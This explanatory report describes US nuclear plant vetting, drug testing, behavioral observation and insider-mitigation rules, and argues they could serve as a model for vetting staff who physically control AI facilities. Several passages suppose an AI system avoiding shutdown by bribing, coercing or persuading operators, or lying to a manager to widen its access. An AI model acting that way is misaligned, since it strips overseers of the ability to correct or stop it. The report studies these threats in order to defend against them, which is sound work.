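# Vetting and monitoring of nuclear plant staff as a model for the people who run AI facilities

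## Why nuclear plants vet their staff and why the idea is raised for AI facilities

In the United States, a nuclear power plant may let people move through its protected areas without an escort only after it has investigated them and judged them trustworthy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, writes two sets of rules for this. The access authorization rules cover how a plant decides who may enter unescorted, and the fitness-for-duty rules cover drugs, alcohol, fatigue and illness among the same people. The company that holds a plant's license, called the licensee, runs the programs, makes the decisions about individuals, and monitors them for as long as they hold a badge.

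Nuclear plants vet and monitor their staff because insiders, people with authorized access, could use that access to do harm, whether willingly, under pressure or because they were deceived. The same worry would arise for AI if governments came to rely on staff to keep physical control of the computers that run advanced systems.

### Who can affect a reactor

*Fitness for Duty Programs*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers licensed operators, who work the reactor's controls and each hold a personal license from the NRC. It also covers maintenance workers on safety-significant equipment, radiation protection and chemistry staff with emergency duties, members of the fire brigade, armed guards and the people who monitor alarms. A maintenance worker who leaves a fault in a backup pump may do more damage than an operator who presses the wrong button, because nobody may notice the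 fault until the pump has to run.

Contractors do some of the vetting, and a licensee may accept their work, but only the licensee can grant access. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that would lengthen the interval between audits from two years to three for licensees' own access programs, but only from one year to two for contractors' programs. The commission's reason is that licensees cannot observe contractors' activities as easily as their own.

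Vetting also covers some people who never enter the plant. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires licensees to vet anyone whose job allows them to take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. Licensees must also vet the officials who make the vetting decisions.

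The site has two security zones. The protected area lies inside the security fence, and the licensee controls every entry to it. Vital areas, further in, contain the equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation. Fences, sensors and armed guards defend both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says such a system is meant to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats. Current rules require at least ten armed responders.

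Physical security starts with detection. A fence sensor detects someone crossing a line where nobody should be, but a worker with a badge crosses the same line through the gate at the start of a shift. A search may turn up a gun, but the tools a saboteur needs could be listed on the day's work order. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) is a paper on personnel security by Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute. According to the paper, insiders have legitimate access, understand the organization and its security regime, and may have authority over colleagues. They also tend to pick up more access than their role requires.

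How thoroughly a plant needs to vet its staff depends on how much harm they could do. Security planners work with target sets, which are combinations of equipment or actions whose loss would lead to serious damage to nuclear fuel. Under the 2026 proposal, some plants could show by analysis that the attackers they must plan for could not cause a serious release of radioactivity, even if no operator or guard stepped in. Those plants could drop the psychological assessment and the full training course in behavioral observation, which teaches staff to notice and report worrying changes in colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission justifies this change on the grounds that human actions pose less risk at such a site.

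### The trustworthy-and-reliable standard

Under the Code of Federal Regulations in force in July 2026, the licensee must have "high assurance" that a person with access is "trustworthy and reliable", to the point that the person poses no unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to the common defense and security. That risk includes the potential to commit radiological sabotage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposes to change those words to "reasonable assurance", the phrase the fitness-for-duty rules already use. The change may be smaller than it sounds. The NRC cites its 2016 decision that the two phrases are functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim at zero risk. Under either wording, a licensee can meet the standard and still give a badge to someone who later does harm. In July 2026 the NRC extended the public comment period on the proposal (*Extension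 of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

In practice, one person, the plant's reviewing official, judges whether someone meets the standard. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission glossary of security terms defines "access-denied" as the status of a person whom this official does not consider trustworthy and reliable after evaluating potentially disqualifying information. The official reviews a file that includes criminal, credit and employment records, references and a psychological assessment.

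The current system dates largely from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued an order on access authorization in January 2003, and plants revised their existing programs. The NRC finished reviewing the plants' new security plans in October 2004, according to its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). That rule was the last to overhaul the access requirements, and licensees had until March 31, 2010 to comply with it.

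Trustworthiness in this sense is separate from technical competence. An operator's license shows that its holder can run a reactor, while an access decision concerns what that person might do once given access. Ordinary usage combines the two, as does a widely accepted model that Martin and Mercer describe, whose four dimensions of trustworthiness are benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The nuclear rules deal with competence mainly through training and licensing, so the access decision concentrates on the other three. A skilled engineer can therefore be denied access that a clerk with no reactor training is granted.

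Unescorted access also differs from a national security clearance, which is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Officials judge clearance applicants against a common set of adjudicative guidelines and then vet them continuously. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, mentions both practices. Nuclear licensees that handle classified material follow a separate part of the regulations for it. Access authorization is a company's decision about whether someone may enter a place or control its equipment. It mainly guards against sabotage, which a person can commit without knowing any secrets.

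The difference matters for AI because secrecy rules could protect a model's design, or the files that contain it, and still do little to stop someone with access to the power supply from sabotaging it.

### The argument for AI facilities

The case for copying these programs assumes a law requiring humans to hold physical control over the computing infrastructure that runs advanced AI. Such a law would require AI facility operators, who could cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to install new hardware. This control is attractive because software cannot physically restore its own power or network connection. Martin and Mercer count physicality among the significant differences between humans and AI systems, because most AI systems can affect the physical world only through something else, such as an infrastructure control system. Most systems therefore cannot yet operate a manual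 switch directly, though Martin and Mercer add that robots and drones are quickly narrowing the gap.

An AI system that could not touch its off switch might still try to influence the person who can, by message, by voice or through other people. A company, a criminal group or a foreign state that wanted the system to keep running might try the same thing. If the attempt succeeded, the facility would still comply with the law on paper because the required person would be at their post, but the protection would be gone. Physical control therefore depends on the people who exercise it. This is the reason for the comparison with nuclear plants, where licensees already have to decide whether people can be trusted with access to dangerous equipment.

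The argument can hold even if no such law exists yet, but it requires that the operators really control the AI system. If the system could block the "off switch" command, or if copies of it were running at other sites, an attacker would gain little by corrupting the operators and society would gain little by vetting them. The argument also assumes that vetting can identify the people who would give in, either in advance or in time to stop them. The existence of the nuclear programs does not establish this empirical claim.

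A saboteur at a reactor usually has to do something, such as open a valve, disable an alarm or let someone in, but an AI facility operator might defeat the arrangement by doing nothing, for instance by leaving the power on for ten minutes after an order to cut it. That gives colleagues less to notice and the operator an easier excuse.

### Bribery, coercion and persuasion

Some insiders act on their own initiative, while others act because an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. Martin and Mercer consider the potentially most harmful insiders to be those whom a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. An AI system, or people working for one, would be such an actor and would have three main routes to a human operator.

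Bribery means offering something of value in return for an act or an omission. For example, a technician with gambling debts might accept $20,000 to plug an unapproved device into a server rack.

Coercion means threatening someone with a loss. For example, an anonymous caller who has obtained an operator's private messages might threaten to send them to his wife unless he ignores the next shutdown order.

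Persuasion means changing what a person believes or wants, by honest argument or by lies, until a harmful act seems right or at least harmless. In a modest example from Martin and Mercer, an AI system gets a human manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its assigned work otherwise.

The routes overlap, since someone who has taken a bribe can then be threatened with exposure. They are still worth distinguishing because they exploit different weaknesses. Bribery works best on someone who wants or needs money, and coercion on someone with something to hide or somebody to protect. An operator who is persuaded may have no debts or secrets and may not think they have done anything wrong. The US government's definition of an insider threat includes such an operator, because it covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo and colleagues, who quote the definition, point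 out that insiders may believe their actions are righteous.

Impairment is a separate concern, and much of fitness for duty deals with it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets five objectives for these programs. Licensees must have reasonable assurance that staff are trustworthy and reliable "as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse", that no substance or other cause impairs them at work, that the workplace is free of illegal drugs and alcohol and their effects, and that someone is managing fatigue. They must also take reasonable measures to detect unfit people early. An impaired operator is less able to do the job, but an operator recruited by an outsider may be sober, rested and highly capable while using that ability for someone else's purpose, which a breath test can't detect.

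The two problems overlap. The same regulations require licensees to make sure that the staff who run the testing programs are not exposed to attempts to influence them because of personal relationships with the people being tested or an undetected drug or alcohol problem. The regulators evidently think addiction can make a person easier to influence. Drug testing may therefore remove some people who would be easy to bribe or blackmail, but it does much less to stop staff from being persuaded by a convincing argument.

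### Measures before and after trust

Personnel security, the general name for protection against human insiders, covers more than vetting. Martin and Mercer sort its measures into three categories. Pre-trust measures, such as pre-employment screening, come before an organization decides to trust a person. In-trust measures, such as continuous monitoring and support for staff, apply once the person has access. Foundations are the capabilities that support both, including governance and workplace culture. Martin and Mercer develop the model to apply it to AI systems as insiders, whereas the concern with AI facility staff is a human insider whom an AI may have turned against the facility.

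The nuclear programs fit the scheme well. Background investigations and psychological assessments are pre-trust measures. Behavioral observation, random testing and periodic rechecks are in-trust measures. The foundations include written policies, audits, and the rule that licensees must also vet the people who do the vetting.

For AI facilities, the second category probably matters more. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. An AI system trying to turn an operator would typically approach someone who had already passed every check and may have been honest at the time.

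These measures have been used for a long time, but it is not certain that any of them work. According to Martin and Mercer, much of personnel security relies on established processes and customs with only a limited basis in evidence, and practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of who will become an insider. The record is also hard to interpret, because an organization that has found no covert insiders may have failed to catch them. The nuclear programs show that an industry can put its whole workforce through such checks and keep operating, but they don't show that the checks stop the people they are meant to stop.

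## The checks a person must pass before receiving access

When someone who has never worked at a nuclear plant applies to be a reactor operator, the plant must complete two sets of checks before the applicant can enter the control room alone. The access authorization rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a background investigation and a psychological assessment. The fitness-for-duty rule adds drug and alcohol tests and questions about past substance abuse. The plant's reviewing official then decides whether to grant access.

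The plant cannot start any part of the investigation until the applicant signs a consent form. The applicant has a right to review what the investigators collect and to correct mistakes, and can withdraw consent at any time. If the applicant withdraws, the plant starts no new checks, but it finishes those already under way, records the reason the applicant gave, and lets other plants see the record. An applicant who fears what a former employer will say therefore can't withdraw without leaving a record. Refusing consent, falsifying the personal history, hiding an earlier denial or failing to report an arrest is sufficient cause to deny access.

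### The background investigation

The applicant first supplies a personal history. The access rule largely lets each plant choose the questions, but the fitness-for-duty rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a written statement covering the past five years, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. The applicant must disclose any use or sale of illegal drugs, abuse of alcohol or legal drugs, refusal to take a test or attempt to cheat on one, and legal or employment action over alcohol or drugs. They must also disclose substance abuse treatment, unless they sought it themselves. These disclosures are mainly relevant to the risk of coercion. A blackmailer can threaten to expose a hidden drug problem and the lie that concealed it, but has little leverage if the employer already knows.

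Next the plant confirms that the applicant is who they claim to be. At a minimum, it validates the Social Security number and, for a foreign national, the claimed immigration status. It also compares the claimed identity with the fingerprint results when those are available. This check guards against an impostor sent by an outside group, but not against someone who gives their true identity and might later take a bribe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal would remove these specific steps from the rule and keep some of them as guidance.

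Investigators then question the applicant's present and former employers about the past three years, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. For the most recent year, they must contact every employer, however brief the job. For the two years before that, they need to contact only the employer the applicant worked for longest in each calendar month. They find out why each job ended, whether the employer would rehire the applicant, and what the applicant did while out of work. If the applicant was a student, they verify at least that the applicant registered for classes and received grades.

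The fitness-for-duty rule requires a parallel check called the suitable inquiry. It covers the same three years and the same selection of employers, but it is meant to verify what the applicant disclosed about drugs and alcohol and to find anything the applicant left out.

The standard for both exercises is "best effort". If an employer does not answer within three business days, the plant records the fact and confirms the employment through another source. This avoids delaying hiring, but the other source may know the dates of a job and not know about a theft. Employers who respond may reveal dishonesty over money, which matters for bribery, or a bitter departure, which might suggest a grievance that a persuasive outsider could exploit, but a dismissal four years ago may not come up.

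For the credit check, the plant reviews everything that a national credit-reporting agency provides about the applicant and looks for misuse of Social Security numbers. If the applicant has lived abroad and lacks a US credit history covering the past seven years, the plant must document its attempts to get financial information from the other country, even if they fail. Heavy debts or missed payments could be signs that a bribe would tempt the applicant. But a credit report doesn't show informal debts, such as money owed to a bookmaker or a relative, and it can't reveal greed in someone who pays every bill on time.

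Investigators also ask people who know the applicant about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. These references cannot be close relatives or members of the applicant's household. The rule doesn't set the number of references or the period they should cover. In principle, a reference could mention gambling, an affair or a strong political attachment, so this check could reveal vulnerability to bribery, coercion or persuasion. Whether it does depends largely on whom the investigators find and how frank those people are.

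Finally, the applicant gives fingerprints so the plant can obtain a criminal history record from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Plants normally submit these requests through the NRC. According to the fingerprint rule at FindLaw, a licensee that already processes them through the FBI under a separate executive order need not submit them again. The reviewing official must evaluate the entire record, no matter how far back it goes. Convictions for theft or fraud would suggest that the applicant might sell access. The record reveals much less about persuasion, because holding an unusual belief is not a crime and so would not appear in it.

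### The psychological assessment

Every applicant for a first badge takes a psychological test. It must be standardized and objective, so everyone answers the same questions and the scoring follows fixed rules instead of an examiner's impression. Such a test typically produces scores on several scales, each based on answers about one trait or type of symptom. The rule does not specify which test to use, but the test must be able to give "indications of disturbances in personality or psychopathology" that could affect whether a person is trustworthy and reliable.

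A psychologist or psychiatrist sets a threshold for each scale in advance. Most staff need no further assessment if none of their scores indicates a problem. If any score does, a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must interview the person.

Reactor operators get a clinical interview regardless of their scores, because the rule requires one for everyone whose job is critical to the safe and secure operation of the plant. This group also includes armed guards, the staff who search for weapons and explosives, the managers who grant access, and the administrators of the plant's computer networks. The network administrators are probably the nearest equivalent to the staff of an AI facility.

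Only a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist with suitable training and experience may conduct the assessment, and they must follow the ethical principles of their profession. If the clinician finds a medical condition or anything else that could make the applicant unfit or unreliable, the plant must make sure the clinician consults medical staff. The evaluation and a recommendation then go to the reviewing official, who makes the decision and may have no clinical training.

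A skilled interviewer could learn something about all three routes, for example by hearing about money worries, a secret or a consuming cause, but the rule doesn't require questions about any of them. The screening studies discussed later address how accurately such tests and interviews identify dangerous people. Some plants with newer designs don't have to carry out the assessment, because they qualify for the lighter program in the eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*.

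### Drug and alcohol tests

The applicant must test negative for drugs and alcohol within the 30 days before the plant grants access. The first alcohol test uses breath or saliva. If it shows a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02 percent or more, a second test on an evidential breath device must confirm the result. If a laboratory drug test is positive, a medical review officer considers whether the result has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. The applicant joins the pool for random testing as soon as the plant collects these specimens.

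After an applicant's first confirmed positive test, the plant may still grant access if a substance abuse expert judges the person fit and draws up plans for treatment and further testing. But an applicant who withdraws the application before the plant can deny it over a first positive test is barred for at least five years. One who substitutes or adulterates a specimen, or refuses to provide one, is barred permanently. The penalties are thus harsher for evasion than for drug use, which makes sense if the aim is to judge trustworthiness as well as sobriety.

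Drug tests offer only limited help against bribery and blackmail, and they help even less before access is granted, because the applicant knows the test is coming and may be able to abstain long enough to pass.

### The decision and the right to challenge it

The reviewing official can grant access only after receiving and weighing all the required information, but can deny it on one disqualifying fact before the rest arrives. The information can be used for a decision for only 30 days. The access rule has no scoring formula or list of automatically disqualifying offenses, so two officials could read the same file and disagree. The applicant must also pass an exam on recognizing worrying behavior in colleagues before receiving a badge.

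Nor can a newcomer get a temporary badge while the checks are pending. The rule is more flexible with people who return after a break, such as contractors who move from plant to plant:

| Time since the person last held access | What the plant must do under the access rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent and a personal history, and verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Complete the employment check within 5 business days after restoring access, or 10 if outside circumstances delay it |
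| More than 365 days but less than 3 years | Check employment since the last period of access and repeat the psychological assessment |
| 3 years or more | Start again as for a new applicant |

These shortcuts apply only if the earlier access ended on good terms. The 10-day extension also requires that the licensee know of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. Even so, someone returning after eleven months away can be inside the plant for a week or two before investigators finish checking where they worked in the meantime.

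People who have not gone through the checks, such as visitors, may enter if an authorized person escorts them. But if one plant has denied someone access, no other plant may let that person into its protected area, even under escort, or let them operate its safety and security systems electronically, even under supervision. The ban ends only if the person goes through the full initial process again and passes.

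Plants share their records on the people they vet. When a plant considers an applicant who has signed a release, other licensees must disclose what they know about any earlier decision to deny or end the person's access. If a plant learns something damaging about a person who holds access elsewhere, it must tell the reviewing official there on the same day. A plant that suspends access only because a check is running late may not report the suspension to other plants as a denial.

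The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 26, Fitness-for-Duty Programs* (2024) explains that plants need such records because an official who has incomplete information on a person may wrongly grant access. Plants must keep records of five-year and permanent bars for drug and alcohol violations for at least 40 years, which the commission chose to cover the longest expected working life. The records must stay available even if the plant closes, since the person could apply somewhere else. Unless AI companies or a government built a comparable system, a data center technician whom one company had dismissed for taking a bribe could still apply to another.

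A rejected applicant is entitled to know the grounds, submit more information and have an impartial and independent review by the company's own management. On written request, the plant must also provide the information behind the denial, though it may conceal the names of its sources. The applicant has no access during the review. The fitness-for-duty rule has a similar procedure for drug and alcohol violations, and it bars anyone who helps run the testing program from conducting the review. The access rule does not require an appeal to an outside body, but it allows plants to release records for a court case or an administrative proceeding that the applicant brings.

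### The operator's license

A badge lets the new employee into the control room, but to work the controls they need a personal license from the NRC under Part 55 of its regulations. The applicant must pass a written examination on the reactor and an operating test. A physician must also examine the applicant, and the plant certifies the applicant's health to the NRC on Form 396. Physicians examine licensed operators again every two years.

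The medical requirement is meant to prevent an operator's illness from causing a dangerous error, such as a collapse during an emergency. It has left open which conditions matter. In 1999 Barry Quigley petitioned the NRC to require an evaluation of known sleeping disorders and to have operators disclose them on Form 396.

### How the rules developed

The two sets of checks began as separate rules. The fitness-for-duty rule, Part 26 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from June 1989. Its main purpose was to prevent and detect impairment from drugs and alcohol, although it also required plants to address stress, fatigue and illness. The access authorization rule followed in 1991. It required plants to decide whom to trust inside the fence, and its original text gave operating plants until April 27, 1992 to put a program in place.

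After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government worried more about people already inside nuclear plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization*, the agency advised plants on September 14 and October 6 to be more alert in granting access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) listed "more thorough employee background investigations" among the results of the security orders that followed, but it keeps the details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much stricter the checks became.

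Fatigue was the main new subject when the NRC rewrote the fitness-for-duty rule in 2008. A 1982 policy had set limits on working hours, including a maximum of 72 hours in seven days, but managers could authorize exceptions and critics doubted the agency could enforce it. Quigley's petition called for binding limits, and 157 of the 176 letters the NRC received about it favored a rule. The plants' owners and their trade association opposed one. Guards' long hours after the 2001 attacks added to the pressure for binding limits. The revision also brought drug testing closer to newer federal guidelines and made the program more consistent with the access rules.

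In 2009, the NRC revised the access rule and made permanent many of the requirements it had imposed by order after the attacks. Those regulations still apply, with later amendments.

### What the checks do not look for

The access rule sets a minimum, and a plant can investigate further, but the rule's text does not require anyone to assess how easily an applicant could be talked into something. The psychological test is meant to detect disorders, which do not include openness to a good argument, loneliness, or a tendency to become attached to people one has met only online. Some tests may detect related traits, such as unusual dependence on others, and a clinician may notice them in an interview. The clinician and the reviewing official then decide whether to treat those traits as a security concern.

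The rule also does little to identify applicants who could be coerced. Credit reports and police records can show some of an applicant's own troubles, but the rule does not require investigators to ask whom the applicant would do anything to protect. An applicant with a sick child but no debts or criminal record could pass every check and still be easy to threaten.

Emotional attachment may be the hardest of these things for a background investigation to find. An applicant's partner and family are the people most likely to know that the applicant spends every evening talking to a new confidant, human or artificial, but investigators are not allowed to use them as references. The rule presumably exists because relatives are biased in the applicant's favor, which is a sound reason if the question is reputation. However, it also leaves the character check relying on friends and colleagues, who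 may never have heard of the relationship.

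## How staff are watched, tested and rechecked after they have access

A background investigation covers an applicant's life only up to the day the plant grants access. After that, the person may run into debt, start drinking or meet someone who wants to exploit them, so nuclear plants keep checking people for as long as they have access. Colleagues watch one another for worrying changes, and staff report their own arrests. The plant tests for drugs and alcohol and limits working hours, and investigators repeat parts of the original check every few years. The NRC (2026) has proposed relaxing several of these requirements, but they stay in force until a final rule takes effect.

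### Behavioral observation

The access authorization rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires everyone with unescorted access to watch their colleagues and be watched by them. Each person completes training and an exam before getting a badge, then takes a refresher about once a year. The fitness-for-duty rule requires similar training on drugs, alcohol and fatigue, and a score of at least 80 percent on the exam.

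The fitness-for-duty course teaches people to recognize illegal drugs and the signs that someone is using or selling them, and to notice when a colleague's work gets worse or their behavior changes. Some signs are physical, such as the smell of alcohol, but others make sense only to someone who knows the person, such as a careful mechanic starting to skip steps in a procedure. The access rule extends the duty to any conduct that might threaten safety or security, including a possible threat of sabotage, but it doesn't list signs. A plant might tell its staff to report a colleague who keeps turning up in rooms where he has no work, or who asks when the guards change shifts.

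A worker who notices something concerning about a colleague must tell the reviewing official, a supervisor or another manager named in the plant's procedures. If the report goes to someone other than the reviewing official, that person must promptly pass it on to the official, who then reassesses the colleague's access. The official decides what the reassessment involves, which might be a talk with the supervisor, a new records check or a session with a psychologist. If the official has reason to question the colleague's trustworthiness or reliability, the official must withdraw or end the colleague's access while the reassessment continues.

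The plant can therefore shut someone out on reasonable doubt, without proving wrongdoing. A worker who permanently loses access because of the inquiry has the same right to an internal review as a rejected applicant.

Once a year, supervisors must also review each person under them who has access, and interview anyone they have seen too little of to form an informed opinion. All of this works only if people report what they see, which they have sometimes failed to do.

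### What good observation programs do

The fullest public guide is the NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors* (NUREG/CR-7183, 2014), which J. R. Crockett and two colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the commission. The NRC considers behavioral observation one of the cornerstones of its fitness-for-duty and security programs. The guide contains 18 recommendations, many of which go beyond what the regulations require.

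Some of the recommendations would suit any workplace program, such as a clear purpose, written procedures, good records and care with personal information. Others deal with the ways observation can fail. A plant should define the traits and behaviors that go with each threat it is guarding against, because staff can do little with a general instruction to be alert. It should watch more closely in areas where safety and security matter most. It should also collect several observations over time, because seeing someone only at the morning safety briefing, for instance, is not enough to judge whether they are fit for work. Staff who report a colleague need protection from reprisals, and independent assessors should regularly check the program against performance measures.

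Crockett and colleagues based these recommendations on a literature review and a comparison of existing programs at the Departments of Energy and State, airport security agencies in the United States and Canada, a university, and a state health department, along with a program that trains police officers to recognize drivers on drugs. The NRC sponsored the work because few earlier reports had brought such information together. But the programs differ a good deal. For example, an airport officer sees a stranger for a few minutes, while a reactor supervisor may have known the same mechanic for ten years.

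The recommendations are best read as informed judgment about what should work. The NRC guide says only that they "would be expected to improve" current programs. The review and comparison behind them cannot show whether plants that follow the advice catch dangerous insiders more often than plants that don't.

The guide also names five risk factors: drug or alcohol use, psychological conditions, fatigue, criminal activities and terrorism. Bribery could count as a criminal activity, but none of the five is a good fit for an operator whom an AI system has talked into something. An AI company that followed the advice to match signs to threats would have to work out its own signs, and some would be hard to interpret. For example, an operator who starts arguing that the shutdown procedure is wrong may be under someone's influence, or may have found a real fault in it.

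The study began with reactor construction sites, where the workforce is large and people come and go. Observation is probably weakest there, since a worker who met a colleague last week doesn't know what is normal for that person. The same would be true of a data center that relies on short-term contractors.

### Arrests, tests and fitness

Staff must promptly report any arrest, charge or conviction, and any other legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance. Minor matters such as parking and speeding tickets are exempt. The reviewing official must evaluate the report and reconsider the person's access on the day it arrives. This helps catch some problems that arise between background checks, but it depends on staff reporting themselves when they have a strong reason not to.

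Plants test staff for drugs and alcohol at random, after certain accidents and when they have cause for suspicion. Random tests deter people only if they can't guess when their turn will come. At a small site, staff may notice patterns in who gets called and when. The NRC proposal would require sites with this problem to join a shared pool, from which an outside administrator would pick people throughout the year. Independent truck drivers are already in such pools. An AI facility with a dozen operators would probably need to join one too.

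The plant gives a worker a for-cause test when their behavior or physical condition suggests substance abuse, or when it receives credible information about it. If a worker appears impaired for any reason, the plant must immediately stop them from working. It then tests them if it suspects drinking or drug use, or does a fatigue assessment if they seem exhausted. If they seem ill or distressed, a qualified professional makes a determination of fitness, judging whether they can work safely and competently.

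The professional might be a physician, a psychologist or a substance abuse expert, depending on the problem. If they find no violation of the drug and alcohol policy but see significant reason to think the person may be impaired on duty, they must declare the person unfit. That finding carries no penalty, so a plant can take a grieving or sick operator off duty without treating them as an offender. This may make colleagues more willing to report concerns.

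When a worker's behavior on the job prompted the fitness determination, current rules require the professional to meet them in person. The NRC proposes to allow video but would require someone with fitness-for-duty training to be in the room with the worker, because a clinician can't smell alcohol over video.

### Work-hour limits

The eCFR limits staff under the fatigue rules to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They must also have a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period, according to an NRC question-and-answer page.

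These limits alone would let a plant schedule someone for very long weeks indefinitely, so the rule also controls average hours. It originally required a minimum average number of days off per week, which depended on the person's job and on whether they worked 8-, 10- or 12-hour shifts. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to replace that minimum with an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter, according to the Federal Register (2011). Plants may now use a 54-hour average instead of the minimum days off, but they must calculate it over six weeks at most, so a quiet month can't offset two months of overwork.

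A plant may waive the limits on working hours for an individual when safety or security requires it. The waiver rule in the eCFR requires a supervisor to assess the person face to face first, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The plant must also document the circumstances, the work and the period the waiver covers. According to the NRC, plants have granted few waivers, and the number has fallen since they began applying the limits in 2009.

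The work-hour limits mainly cover people who do hands-on work, such as operators, maintenance workers and guards. The NRC left out engineers who do calculations because other people check their work, according to *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group. A tired engineer may miscalculate the load on an emergency generator, for example, but a second engineer must check the calculation independently and a third person must approve it.

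### Sanctions

Penalties under the fitness-for-duty rule increase with repetition, and they are harshest for cheating. These are the minimums:

| Violation | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive drug or alcohol test | Loss of access for 14 days |
| Second confirmed positive test | Loss of access for 5 years |
| Using, selling or possessing illegal drugs on duty or inside the protected area | Loss of access for 5 years |
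| Any further violation after a 5-year bar | Permanent bar |
| Refusing a test or trying to cheat on one | Permanent bar |

Someone who fails a first test can return after two weeks only if a professional judges them fit and the plant tests them again. The plant must then keep testing them.

The proposal would make one of these rules stricter. A worker who admits to taking somebody else's prescription medicine would fail the test on that admission alone. At present, the reviewing physician must also find clinical signs of drug abuse.

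The access rule has no comparable scale for other misconduct. If a technician accepts money from a stranger or hides a foreign contact, the reviewing official decides how that affects the technician's access. The nuclear rules are therefore most precise about drugs and alcohol, and leave more to judgment on the conduct that would matter most at an AI facility.

### Periodic rechecks

Plants must update the criminal history and credit check of each person with unescorted access every five years. For people in critical positions, such as reactor operators, armed guards and computer network administrators, plants must update these checks every three years and repeat the psychological assessment every five. If a recheck is overdue, the plant must withdraw the person's access until the recheck is complete. Plants also send information on who holds unescorted access to the Threat Screening Center,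 the part of the FBI that maintains the government's terrorist watchlist.

The psychological reassessment is the only one of these checks that re-examines a person's state of mind, and most staff never have one. The repeat credit check is the most relevant to bribery.

### The insider mitigation program

Several offices run these checks, so a drug-testing manager, a reviewing official, a guard captain and a network administrator could each see one piece of a problem and miss the rest. Since 2009, the regulations have required every plant to have an insider mitigation program that brings their work together (Code of Federal Regulations 2024, section 73.55(b)(9)).

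The program requires the plant to monitor whether people with access are trustworthy and reliable, both at the start and afterwards. The plant must also use defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, to reduce the harm an insider could do. To do this, it must combine elements of its access authorization, fitness-for-duty, cybersecurity and physical protection programs. The NRC's proposed text would keep the requirement under a new paragraph number and covers insiders who are "active, passive, or both". In security usage, a passive insider gives attackers information and an active one takes part in the attack.

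The physical and cyber measures can work even when nobody suspects anything. A plant has two alarm stations, and the operator in one cannot switch off a detection point or unlock a controlled door unless the operator in the other knows and agrees. Someone who had bribed one operator would have to bribe or deceive the other as well. At least every 31 days, a manager must approve the list of people who may enter each vital area and remove those who no longer need to go there. The plant must also control keys, combinations and passwords to reduce the chance of compromise.

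Under the two-person rule in Section 73.55, plants must ensure that nobody is alone in a vital area, but only when they have credible information about a threat to the site. At other times, one authorized worker may be alone with vital equipment. If an AI system had quietly won over that worker, there might be no warning to trigger the rule.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The NRC (2026) announced the resulting proposal on June 23 and published it in the Federal Register three days later. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the rule would focus on credible risks and eliminate unnecessary burden "without compromising security".

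The proposal would change the repeat checks as follows. The last column applies to plants that join a government program that notifies them when a staff member has a new criminal record.

| Check | Current interval | Proposed interval | Proposed interval with continuous notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history, most staff | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Criminal history, critical positions | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
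| Credit history, most staff | 5 years | No repeat | No repeat |
| Credit history, critical positions | 3 years | No repeat | No repeat |
| Psychological reassessment, critical positions | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Approval of vital area access lists | 31 days | 31 days | 6 months |

The NRC argues that a credit check is important when a plant first decides whether to trust someone but that repeating it adds little. It says criminal history updates and behavioral observation are better at revealing later problems. It cites operating experience but gives no figures on how often repeat credit checks have found anything. The argument is weaker for bribery than for other risks. A worker who falls deep into debt five years after joining has committed no crime and may show no sign of it at work, so both remaining checks could miss the debt.

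The annual supervisory review would no longer be required for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to form an informed and reasonable opinion of them. The NRC considers the review redundant in such cases. That makes sense if supervisors act on what they notice. But the review also requires supervisors to think about each person once a year, which daily contact may not prompt them to do, especially when someone changes slowly.

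The case for continuous arrest notices is stronger. The FBI's Rap Back service notifies subscribers of new criminal activity by people who have undergone a fingerprint check. A plant that subscribes can learn of an arrest without waiting years for the next update or relying on the employee to report it. To qualify for the longer intervals, a plant would have to join the program through an agreement with the NRC. The NRC's explanation focuses on plants that join, but the proposed text would also lengthen the interval from three years to five for critical staff at plants that do not.

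Several other changes would reduce oversight of the programs themselves. Besides the longer audit intervals, plants would keep some access records for three years instead of five and give fitness-for-duty refresher training every two years instead of every year. A plant now has to notify the NRC within 24 hours of a significant drug or alcohol violation by any supervisor. The new rule would cover only supervisors who direct work that matters for safety or security.

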